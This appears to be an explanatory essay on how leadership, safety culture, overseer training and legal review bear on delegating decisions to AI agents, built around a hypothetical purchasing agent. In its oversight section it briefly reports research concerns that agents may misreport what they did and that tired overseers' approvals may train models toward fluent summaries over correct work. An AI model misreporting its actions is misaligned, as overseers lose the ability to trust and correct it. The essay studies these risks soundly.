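# Organisational culture, leadership understanding and the safe delegation of decisions to AI systems

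## What an organisation hands over when it deploys an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software along the way. To move a passenger to a later flight, for example, an airline's agent looks up the booking, checks which seats are free, changes the ticket and writes to the passenger. Organisations have begun to give agents work that employees used to do or had to approve. When an agent makes a mistake, it has already taken the wrong action by the time anyone reads about it, whereas a wrong answer on a screen harms nobody until someone acts on it.

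Whether the handover is safe depends partly on how reliable the agent is and what engineers let it access. It may also depend on what executives know about the agent, how colleagues respond to warnings, whether the people watching it know what to look for, and when lawyers join the discussion. How much these organisational factors matter is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, from accident inquiries, experiments on people who supervise machines, and the history of earlier technologies.

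### Delegation and advice

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier business AI by who takes the action. Conventional systems gave a recommendation for a person to act on, whereas agents make the purchase, send the message or modify the system themselves.

Suppose a firm makes ovens for restaurants, and a purchasing clerk monitors the stock of gaskets, fans and sheet steel, asks suppliers for prices and places the orders. The firm buys software that recommends what to order and from whom. The software only advises her, so nothing is ordered while she is on holiday. Later, the firm replaces it with an agent that reads the stock file, asks for quotes, picks a supplier, places the order and schedules the payment. The firm has now delegated the decision to the agent, which will keep placing orders in her absence, including bad ones, until somebody intervenes.

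Delegation means giving an agent authority to decide or act within stated limits while a person or body stays answerable. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation is more than dividing up a task. In their definition, authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome also pass to the delegate. For the oven-maker, accountability is difficult to transfer. The firm can have an agent do the choosing and ordering, but the agent has no job to lose and no money, so the firm must still pay the supplier.

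The oven-maker is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, whether or not it also built the agent. The clerk, if she keeps her job, becomes an overseer, a person assigned to monitor the agent and given the means to correct or stop it.

A permission is anything the agent is technically able and allowed to do, such as read a file, send a payment or delete a record. Permissions easily become broader than the task requires. If the project team copies a clerk's login for the agent, and that login allows changes to suppliers' bank details, the agent can make those changes too, though nobody decided that it should. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the software vendor Kovant, describes a similar case in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). An agent may have permission to query data on customers' preferences, but while it books a trip for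 one traveller it should be able to see only that traveller's data. He proposes that permissions change with the task. Vendors have an interest in such a remedy, but the problem he describes is real, because permissions can allow an action that is wrong in its context.

Delegation is safe when its limits fit the agent's reliability and the possible harm, and when someone can notice and stop errors in time. The agent can still make some errors. How quickly someone must catch them depends on the action. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by criteria that include how hard the result is to check and how far anyone can undo it; a draft email is reversible, but a financial trade, a deleted database or an email already sent outside the firm is not. The oven-maker can return a box of standard screws but not steel that a supplier has already cut to size, and a payment to a fraudster is gone before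 the monthly report comes out. An agent may therefore be safe to trust with buying screws but not steel, even if its error rate is the same for both.

### Five choices about one purchasing agent

Suppose an operations director has to approve an AI agent. She has seen the vendor's demonstration and a forecast of savings, but she may not have seen a list of the systems the agent can enter or an account of how it went wrong in trials. With that information, she could narrow the agent's job or limit it to lower-risk work for the first few months, which is roughly what Deloitte recommends. Without it, she is approving whatever the project team happens to have built. Executives do sometimes approve agents this way. One AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed found that their organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running.

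The finance director will probably give the agent the clerk's old spending limit, since it is already in the policy. But that limit was set for a person who placed a handful of orders a day, and it caps each order rather than the total. A lawyer will also want to know whether the firm is bound by an order above the limit, and how losses are handled in the contract with the agent's vendor. At this stage the lawyer can still change the limit, the records the agent keeps and the contract, but after a bad order can mostly just argue about who pays.

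Someone must then review the orders. The clerk could check each one before it goes out, look over a sample on Fridays, or wait for the system to flag something odd. Tomašev and colleagues call these continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. They also use the idea of a span of control from management research, meaning the number of subordinates one manager can handle. They argue that firms need to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, but they do not give a number.

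The clerk also needs to know how the agent fails. If a warehouse worker typed 4,000 fans into the stock request instead of 40, a human buyer would very likely ring the warehouse. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over, and they say that current AI systems comply with any request that does not violate a hard rule. An order for 4,000 fans violates none if it is under the spending limit. They propose building agents that pause over requests that are permitted but odd in context. Until a firm has such an agent, the clerk has to question odd requests herself, and she can do that only if she knows that the agent will not.

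Noticing a problem is of little use if the clerk cannot stop the agent. Perhaps only IT staff can suspend it, and they leave at five. Or she may be able to stop it herself, but doing so also stops the delivery of parts, and the last person who held up the production line got into trouble. Aviation researchers coined the term "authority gradient" for large differences in rank or experience that keep people from speaking up, and Tomašev and colleagues note that medical researchers have since traced a significant share of errors to how senior practitioners supervise. Whether the clerk stops the agent depends partly on her training and partly on how she has seen others treated for doing so. That treatment reflects the organisation's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how much weight safety gets in daily work.

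The last question is who answers for a bad order. The agent buys a year's supply of the wrong heating element from a new supplier who takes no returns. The clerk approved the order in a batch of sixty, the finance director set the limit, the operations director approved the project, and another company built the agent. If nobody decided beforehand who is responsible, each of the four can blame one of the others, and a person who expects someone else to be blamed has less reason to look closely.

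So leaders come in at the approval and the spending limit, the overseer at the review and the stop button, and lawyers at the limit and at the question of who answers. Each entry carries a claim that evidence could support or sink:

- Delegation is safer where leaders understand what an agent may do and how it fails, and where the culture they maintain lets a warning reach someone who will act on it.
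- Overseers whom the firm has trained catch and stop errors that untrained staff would let through.
- Lawyers who join before deployment prevent harm, and do more than decide who pays for it.

Consultants tend to treat all this as settled. Deloitte tells companies to involve senior leaders, make oversight part of everyone's job and bring legal and compliance staff into governance early. In support, it reports that enterprises whose senior leaders actively shape AI governance get significantly more business value than those that leave the work to technical teams. But more business value doesn't mean more safety, because the oven-maker could save a lot on gaskets in the same year that its clerk stops reading the orders.

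### Formal and real authority

The obvious precaution is for the oven-maker to have the purchasing manager approve every large order the agent prepares. Formally, the agent would then only recommend large orders and the manager would decide, but it is less clear whether that would be true in practice.

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision in practice. Real authority goes to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative. Park (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on the decision.

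The manager's screen shows three suppliers with prices, delivery dates and a sentence of reasoning, with the agent's top-ranked option first. He does not see the eight suppliers the agent dropped, one of them because its website was slow to load that morning. He also does not see that the agent ranked the offers on price, when he would have put delivery first because a big order was due. He reads for a minute and signs. He has exercised his formal authority over the purchase, but the agent had made most of the decisions before he opened the screen.

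Managers have always signed off on shortlists that somebody else drew up, and Aghion and Tirole were writing about human organisations. When a clerk draws up the list, the manager can ask why she left a supplier out, teach her to give delivery more weight, or give the job to someone else. Park argues that an AI system from an outside vendor is harder to correct in this way. The vendor shapes the system's values in training, and the firm can adjust only prompts and workflow. The firm therefore delegates its judgement to a system whose boundaries a third party controls, and its managers are accountable for decisions whose range they did not set.

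Park puts a measure on this. Suppose that a system, when someone puts a two-way choice to it many times in neutral terms, recommends option B with probability *p*. The distance its behaviour must travel before the recommendation tips over to A is, in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), at least

½ ln(0.5 / *p*) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − *p*)).

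This comes to about 0.51 at *p* = 0.90, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999. In Park's model, the vendor's training largely fixes how much movement is available in a given situation, and no prompt can increase it. A system that almost always prefers B may therefore keep recommending B, however good the manager's reasons for A are.

Park's experiments partly support the idea. Park gave language models 20 management scenarios, each with two options, and varied the circumstances. Because anyone can download the parameters of Meta's Llama, Park could compare versions from before and after the training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The later version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, though the evidence on them is indirect because outsiders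 cannot test the versions from before that training.

Those scenarios involved values such as honesty and physical safety, which may not be at stake in a choice between two gasket suppliers. Some rigidity is also welcome, since a purchasing agent should not be open to persuasion by email to pay a bribe. Park tested models rather than managers, so on this evidence the claim that a manager loses control of a decision by signing what a system has framed still rests on economic theory. The claim is plausible, which is reason enough not to treat a signature as proof that a person decided.

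### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Two large surveys give a rough idea, and a company that sells AI services stands behind each of them.

In August and September 2026, the market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers for Avanade, a consulting and technology firm. All worked at organisations with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, more than half said the AI their teams use can either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The share ranged from 54% for standalone generative tools, which write text or code, to 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents.

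That is less delegation than it sounds, because the survey covered five kinds of AI, including chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps). Even a chatbot that tells customers the opening hours acts without routine review. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives narrower figures from the same survey. In it, 19% said that generative AI in their teams completes defined processes from beginning to end without routine human approval, while 29% said that their organisations require explicit approval before it acts. The 19% are closer to the position of the oven-maker, though a "process" may just be drafting a document, with no spending involved.

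The managers surveyed were uneasy about the arrangement. 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group also said that the way their companies approve, monitor and control AI needs to be more effective. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI at speed, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. And 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, which means the oven-maker's fifth choice had not been made. Help Net Security does not say who the 37% is a share of, so it may describe all 3,600 respondents or only some of them.

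Deloitte's survey, which is a year older, included questions specifically about agents. It covered 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Of these, 23% said their companies used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to do so within two years. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing them. In a later article, Deloitte lists what such a model contains: clear boundaries between what an agent may decide alone and what needs a person's approval, monitoring that flags odd behaviour as it happens, and a record of everything the agent did. The oven-maker has none of these at the start of its project. Deloitte describes the sample on its *State of AI in the Enterprise* web page as organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so the 23% probably overstates how common agents were among all companies in 2025.

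A September 2026 survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, appears more positive. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents said their organisations encourage the use of agents, 47% with defined controls in place and 40% while controls are still being developed. "Defined" is a lower bar than "mature", and the two firms surveyed different people, so the 47% does not show that governance doubled in a year. Only 5% of OneTrust's respondents said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system.

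Surveys of this kind are likely to overstate the gap between ambition and control, because their sponsors sell services to close it. A finding that four in five companies lack mature governance also identifies potential customers. Avanade published an earlier survey, *Mid-market organizations bullish about AI, expecting up to 4X returns*, when it launched services for the problems the survey reported. This doesn't make the numbers false, but it does affect which questions a sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the headline.

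Respondents have reasons to misreport their progress with AI, usually by overstating it. ap Verlag's *Deutsche Unternehmen überschätzen ihre KI-Reife* reports that 75% of respondents in the Avanade survey said their company publicly presents itself as more mature in AI than it is. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* adds that 77% rated their own teams as established, advanced or "AI-first", but only 18% said they had really reshaped how those teams work.

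Even a candid manager can describe only the AI systems he believes are running. Protiviti's *Nearly Half of Large Enterprises Lack Full Visibility Into AI Use* (2026), a survey of about 345 executives, board members and IT leaders, reports that 47% of large organisations said they could not fully see which AI tools their employees use. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* describes a survey of 750 enterprise leaders by AvePoint, a vendor of data-management software. Of the leaders who were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised AI-related access to data, 72% had suffered such an incident in the previous twelve months. The figure was 62% among the "extremely confident", so confidence is perhaps only a weak sign of actual control. In the same survey, 21.1% of organisations could not account for agents that staff use without approval.

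Surveys are even weaker evidence about causes. Protiviti found that organisations with a formal AI governance framework report better visibility of AI use and more confidence in managing its risks. But the same people answered both questions, and an executive who has just paid for a framework has a strong motive to feel well informed.

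## Four views of what makes delegation unsafe

People who study or run automated systems disagree about why delegation goes wrong. Some blame the organisation around the system, some blame the limits of human attention, and some blame pressure that wears down good intentions. A fourth group replies that leaving a useful system switched off also does harm. Each group would give the oven-maker different advice about its purchasing agent.

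### The organisation is the weak point

A system can do harm while every part of it works as specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine-learning model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. The model used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

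The first premise of the organisational view is that safety depends on the whole system, which includes the software, the people who set its goals, the incentives they work under and the routines they use to review and repair it. A reliable model is only one component, so testing the model alone cannot show that the rest of the system is safe.

The second premise is that organisations fail in ways that investigators have seen many times. Kroll and colleagues list six: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth and release dates over caution, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The risk department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half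 years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that brought the bank down.

The habit of pushing responsibility downwards matters most for overseers. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, whether or not she could have prevented it. The term probably fits the clerk who approved the wrong heating element in a batch of sixty orders.

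The last premise is that technical safeguards work only if the organisation acts on what they find. An audit that finds a fault does not prevent harm if leaders release the product anyway. So unprepared leaders and staff can make good technology ineffective, and a firm that wants to delegate safely has to change how it makes decisions as well as the technology it buys.

This does not mean the firm should buy a culture programme. Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. They cite experiments in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effect when that person did not actually disagree. They think a warning is more likely to count if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

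Their example is the "error budget" of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Management decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate, and once a service exceeds that amount, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often still overrule them, but only through a deliberately burdensome process that includes a written review afterwards. The oven-maker could decide before launch to suspend the agent after three wrong orders in a month. The clerk could then stop it without having to win an argument first.

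A weakness of this view is that most of its evidence comes from disasters. An investigator who looks for rushed schedules and ignored warnings after an explosion will probably find them, but many firms have both and never have an explosion. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology. If nearly every firm has them, they are of little use for predicting which firm will have an accident. Kroll and colleagues also say that researchers have done little to test whether popular remedies, such as documenting datasets and models, improve safety.

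### Human attention is the weak point

The classic argument about overseers is older than the AI systems it now concerns. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), considered industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process while an operator watched, ready to take over. Designers often thought of the operator as unreliable and tried to eliminate him, she observed, but they left him whatever they could not work out how to automate. That usually meant three tasks, and she thought automation had undermined his ability to do each of them:

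1. He has to notice rare faults. Research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
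2. He has to take over when the process goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to acquire it, whereas he has to act at once, and at a moment when something unusual is happening.
3. He has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right. But the firm installed the computer because it decides faster or better than he does. He cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and if human judgement was not good enough for the job, he has no clear basis for preferring his own.

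Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone actively controlling the system could do. She also argued that the less often a system needs help, the less practice its operator gets, so the best automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The oven-maker's first overseer is the clerk who used to do the buying, so she knows which supplier always delivers late in August. Her successor will never have placed an order and will lack that experience. Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators also watched over the new systems in the plants of her day, and that the systems in effect depended on their skills.

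Some of Bainbridge's remedies are technical. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, it should shut down automatically. Systems should fail obviously rather than compensate for a fault until it is out of control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Other remedies keep operators in practice by letting them control the process by hand for part of each shift or by training them on a simulator. If a failure would unfold within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

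Not all of this applies to a purchasing clerk, who has more time than a reactor operator. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents bring difficulties of their own. An agent takes many steps, faster than a person can review them, and it may misreport what it did. They also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because an agent may ask for permission so often that she stops reading the requests (approval fatigue), and she practises the underlying work less.

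Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a fluent summary, training may favour fluent summaries over correct work, and the next version will be harder to oversee. They present this loop as a possibility. Some of their evidence that AI use erodes critical thinking is preliminary, including people's own reports of losing concentration.

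As remedies, they ask developers to build in pauses at consequential steps, let overseers record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, and show related actions together so that overseers can judge them as a whole. They ask deployers to provide breaks, rotation, training in recognising fatigue, and regular practice at the work without AI. Deployers can also plant known errors in the agent's output to check whether overseers catch them. The measures are meant to be combined, and some, such as breaks and planted errors, do not depend on overseers noticing that their judgement is slipping.

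Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. They partly accept the objection that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem, but say that explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them closely, and no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long. They also say that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances in alignment needed to make oversight unnecessary.

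*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) extends the argument from control rooms to the law. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

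An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp them. Green argues that giving that person real discretion does not help much either, because most research finds that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they defer to poor advice and overrule good advice. He notes an exception, an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he concludes that such policies provide a false sense of security, because if most overseers cannot do what the policy assumes, their presence makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the official who uses it.

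Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing the human. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A private firm has no public to consult, but its board could ask for the same evidence. For example, the oven-maker's directors could refuse to launch the agent until the clerk had caught a reasonable share of bad orders in a trial.

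Taking all this too far risks treating people mainly as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the study of people at work for doing so. It argues that variation in how people perform is indispensable, and that few of the field's usual solutions, including procedures and automation, would work without it. For example, a buyer who rings the warehouse about an order for 4,000 fans may be doing something no procedure told her to do.

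### Pressure is the weak point

Well-informed leaders and attentive overseers may still gradually come to accept unsafe practices. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the people who authorised the final launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 were competent and experienced, and sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the "amoral calculator" theory of disasters, in which executives knowingly trade safety for profit. They follow the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used the *Challenger* case to describe the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because none has yet led to disaster.

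The argument has four premises, each a mechanism that Barkett and colleagues take from research on organisational failure. All four could operate at the oven-maker without anybody behaving badly.

At first the clerk reads all sixty orders in a batch. In the busy season the operations director asks why parts are late, so the clerk reads only twenty. This is production pressure, and it also shifts the burden of proof. The project team once had to show that the agent was safe, but now the clerk has to show that it is dangerous if she wants to slow it down.

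Nothing seems to go wrong for several months, and everyone concludes that twenty is enough. Barkett and colleagues call this false assurance from prior success. Meanwhile, the agent has twice ordered the wrong fan, but the warehouse recorded both cases as returns and the clerk never heard about them. They call this structural secrecy, which can arise without a cover-up when departments keep separate records. Independent oversight has also eroded, because the internal auditor, who has worked happily with the project team for two years, now accepts the team's own figures.

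Barkett and colleagues infer that an organisation can complete every safety process and still become less safe, because the drift happens through those processes, so more rules and better intentions are not enough. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of command responsible for deadlines and have the authority to halt a deployment. They also want outside evaluators who can publish what they find, and anonymous incident reports like those in American aviation. Finally, they would reverse the burden of proof again, so that each expansion of a system's use requires positive evidence of safety.

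They write about the companies that develop the most advanced AI, which face international rivalry as well as commercial competition. An oven-maker faces neither on that scale, though it does have delivery deadlines. They acknowledge that their historical cases, three very well-documented failures, can show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in disaster. The remedy also has a difficulty, because their fourth mechanism applies to outside checkers too. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the US aviation regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

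Drift is also hard to distinguish from learning. If the clerk reads fewer orders after a year, she may have become complacent or learned which orders need reading. Barkett and colleagues suggest testing AI developers by checking whether they revise their safety policies after new safety information or after moves by competitors. A deployer could similarly compare the dates on which it relaxed an agent's limits with the dates of its error reports and busy seasons.

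### Excess caution is a cost too

If a firm delays an AI agent for a year, people keep making the decisions, and they cause harm too. Clerks pay fraudulent invoices, and tired engineers leave faults unrepaired overnight. Green's own article describes how judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people detained. The judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. People who worry about excess caution therefore think the right comparison for an AI agent is the process it would replace.

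Their next premise is that most of us make this comparison badly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. The participants then chose whether to tie their reward to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, a tendency they named algorithm aversion.

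Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, describes something similar among engineers. He works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group, which runs more than 12 million network devices and handles about 3,000 incidents a day. In his account, the hardest barrier to letting AI repair faults without approval was a "trust deficit". Managers treated human errors as lessons but AI errors as system failures, and they judged the AI by the worst thing it could conceivably do. Some engineers also felt it threatened their professional identity. Bainbridge (1983) describes blunter resistance at a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

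Malik reports that once the AI could act alone, the average time to resolve an incident fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes, and the system dealt with 96.6% of qualified incidents without human help. He also reports that its actions caused no incidents in the two most severe categories. If these figures are right, every month of unnecessary approval left customers with faults that lasted hours longer than they had to. On this view, organisations should weigh the harm from delay alongside the harm from error, and extend an agent's authority as its record justifies it.

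Microsoft has an interest in these figures, though, because it sells AI and cloud services, and Malik is reporting on his own group's work. The group began with frequent, simple incidents in which mistakes had few consequences. The 5-minute average covers only the incidents that the AI resolved alone, so some of the improvement may reflect which incidents those were. The managers also seem to have had some reason to be reluctant. While people still approved each repair, the AI's recommendations were 94% accurate. At that rate, a system handling all 3,000 daily incidents would have been wrong about 180 times a day.

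The research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, which do not by themselves carry out actions such as sending money to a fraudster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This is encouraging for a manager trying to get a good system into use, but it should worry Green, because it suggests that a token amount of control may be enough to make people comfortable.

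### What a firm could accept from all of them

These views overlap. Kroll and colleagues draw on both Bainbridge and Vaughan. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to bar anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it, which is a remedy for both pressure and inattention. Barkett and colleagues consider a strong internal safety culture necessary but insufficient without outside checks.

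Even Malik, the keenest on autonomy, found that investing heavily in safety mechanisms sped up adoption, because managers will give a system more authority if they can contain and reverse its mistakes. He also thinks that even the most sophisticated system will fail in an organisation whose culture does not support it. The managers in Avanade's survey seem to want both speed and safety, since most asked for quicker authorisation and better controls.

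The oven-maker could therefore satisfy nearly everyone at the start. It could limit the agent to buying standard screws, cap its daily spending, and have the clerk place some orders by hand each week. Someone outside the project team could then decide whether the agent's record justified letting it buy steel. Arguments would begin when the firm could not afford all of this, or when the clerk and the operations director disagreed about whether to stop the agent.

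### Questions on which they part

- Do leaders approve unsafe agents because they do not understand them, or because they have reasons to hurry? Deloitte's advice emphasises leaders' involvement, Barkett and colleagues expect competent people to drift anyway, and Kroll and colleagues blame both poor risk perception and incentives. Suppose executives received a plain account of how an agent fails, while their deadlines and bonuses stayed the same. If they then narrowed its permissions, Barkett and colleagues would have to give more weight to knowledge. If they approved it unchanged, briefing directors would look like a poor remedy.

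- Can an organisation catch its own drift? Kroll and colleagues think that commitments made in advance can give warnings force, though they look to regulation where safety conflicts with a firm's interests. Barkett and colleagues want outside checks in any case. They would have reason to reconsider if staff at many firms had halted profitable deployments with no outsider involved. Evidence that firms with good safety-culture scores still ignore warnings near a deadline would support them.

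- Can training keep an overseer competent? Green doubts that people can do what oversight policies ask of them, while Mitchell and colleagues think that training and practice help if the system's design supports them. A fair test would plant errors after months in which the agent had made almost none. Green should soften his view if trained overseers still caught them. If they missed as many as untrained colleagues did, Mitchell and colleagues would have to rely more on design.

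- Can limits built into software replace prepared people? A spending cap works whether or not the clerk is paying attention. If firms with strict technical limits and badly prepared staff avoided serious losses, this would count against the claim that unprepared organisations defeat good technology. If managers raised the caps whenever they became inconvenient, it would count in favour.

- Do lawyers who join early change what an agent may do? No camp makes lawyers central. Kroll and colleagues, however, list the routing of findings through legal and public-relations departments among the signs that a company suppresses bad news, and anyone worried about slow review will expect lawyers to add to it. Cases in which early legal advice led to narrower permissions and fewer losses would answer both concerns. Longer files and unchanged permissions would confirm them.

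- Is the agent more dangerous than the people it would replace? Answering this takes a count of the harm each does on the same kind of work, including rare and very expensive mistakes. If the agent made fewer errors and its worst losses were no larger, the case for holding it back would be weak. If a single payment to a fraudster wiped out several years of savings, the managers whom Malik accuses of fixating on the worst case would have been right.

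## Do leaders lack understanding, or reasons to act?

Suppose the operations director approved giving the purchasing agent the clerk's old login, which lets it change suppliers' bank details. Perhaps nobody told her what the login allowed, or perhaps she knew, but the IT department needed three weeks to set up a narrower login and she had promised the savings for this quarter. A one-page briefing might fix the problem if she didn't know, but it would tell her nothing new if she had already accepted the risk to save time.

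Leaders may not know which agents are running or what those agents can reach. This ignorance makes an agent unsafe only if it leads them to misjudge how likely or how serious a failure would be. They must also act on that misjudgement, by setting the limits too wide and funding little oversight because they see little risk. Neither step is certain. A director who knows nothing about agents may fear them and set limits that are far too tight, and one who underestimates the risk may still inherit sensible limits from a cautious finance department.

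### Which agents are running

The first step has the most evidence behind it, though vendors collected nearly all of it. Veeam, which sells data-protection software, reports its survey of 600 senior executives in *AI's promise is colliding with a data and AI trust gap*. It found that 65% of chief executives believed they had a full inventory of their organisation's AI, compared with 48% of technical leaders. The difference matters because, as Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* points out, the chief executive usually sets the rules on risk.

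Some of that gap may reflect differences between firms, unless the two groups worked at the same companies. The technical leaders were probably too optimistic as well. In the same survey, 95% of organisations reported that employees used AI without authorisation, which makes it hard to believe that about half of them had a complete list.

An inventory is also only a start, since the oven-maker's list might say "purchasing agent" and leave out the bank details. In the survey, only 29% of organisations running AI said they could identify within minutes of a failure which systems the AI had accessed, and 25% said they could identify what actions it had taken. Information about access and actions is closer to what a leader would need before setting a permission.

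It is less clear that leaders' lack of knowledge creates the gaps. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, 70% said that teams across the business deploy technology faster than the IT department can track, and 80% said that their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation. Chief executives who demand speed may therefore be causing the gaps. If so, a course on how agents work would not close them. IBM sells systems for controlling AI, so it has an interest in finding that companies have lost control.

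TechRepublic's *Most EMEA Executives Don't Fully Understand Their AI Dependencies* (2026) gives a more dramatic figure from another IBM study. Around 90% of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not fully understand how their organisations depended on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. But "fully" is a very high bar, which most executives probably wouldn't meet for more familiar systems such as payroll.

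### How leaders judge the risk

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026) describes a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Three-quarters of the directors said they knew at least as much about AI as their peers. But more than a third of the chief executives said their board overestimates which human capabilities AI can replace, nearly 40% said it lacks an informed view of how AI is changing their growth strategy, and about 60% said it is rushing.

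The directors' answer is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. If most directors know about the same amount, three-quarters of them can truthfully say they know as much as their peers or more, even if all of them know very little. The chief executives were assessing boards that can dismiss them, and one who is behind schedule has a reason to call the board impatient. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* notes that the survey does not establish which side is right.

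BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, recommends that chief executives personally educate their boards about AI. But as The Next Web observes, a board that has learned about AI from its chief executive is badly placed to judge that executive's AI plans.

Directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think that their company was moving too slowly, which BCG attributes to fear of missing out. If this is right, some of the pressure to move faster may come from uninformed directors, and education would relieve some of it. But at most about 70 of the 274 directors rated themselves behind their peers or were unsure, and the survey measured their confidence rather than their knowledge.

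Leaders may also worry about the wrong kind of failure. Sharma argues in *From systems of record to systems of trust* that boards expect an agent to crash or make things up, when the greater danger is that it pursues a flawed target very well. His example is a procurement agent that presses a critical supplier for discounts until the supplier collapses. The article is an opinion piece without data, but the oven-maker could face the same problem. It may have only one supplier who can cut its steel, and a report on the agent would show rising savings until that supplier stopped delivering.

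A director who wants to be better informed may well ask an AI system, which could worsen her judgement. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published by *Harvard Business Review*, with more than 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a second forecast.

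Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the peer group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

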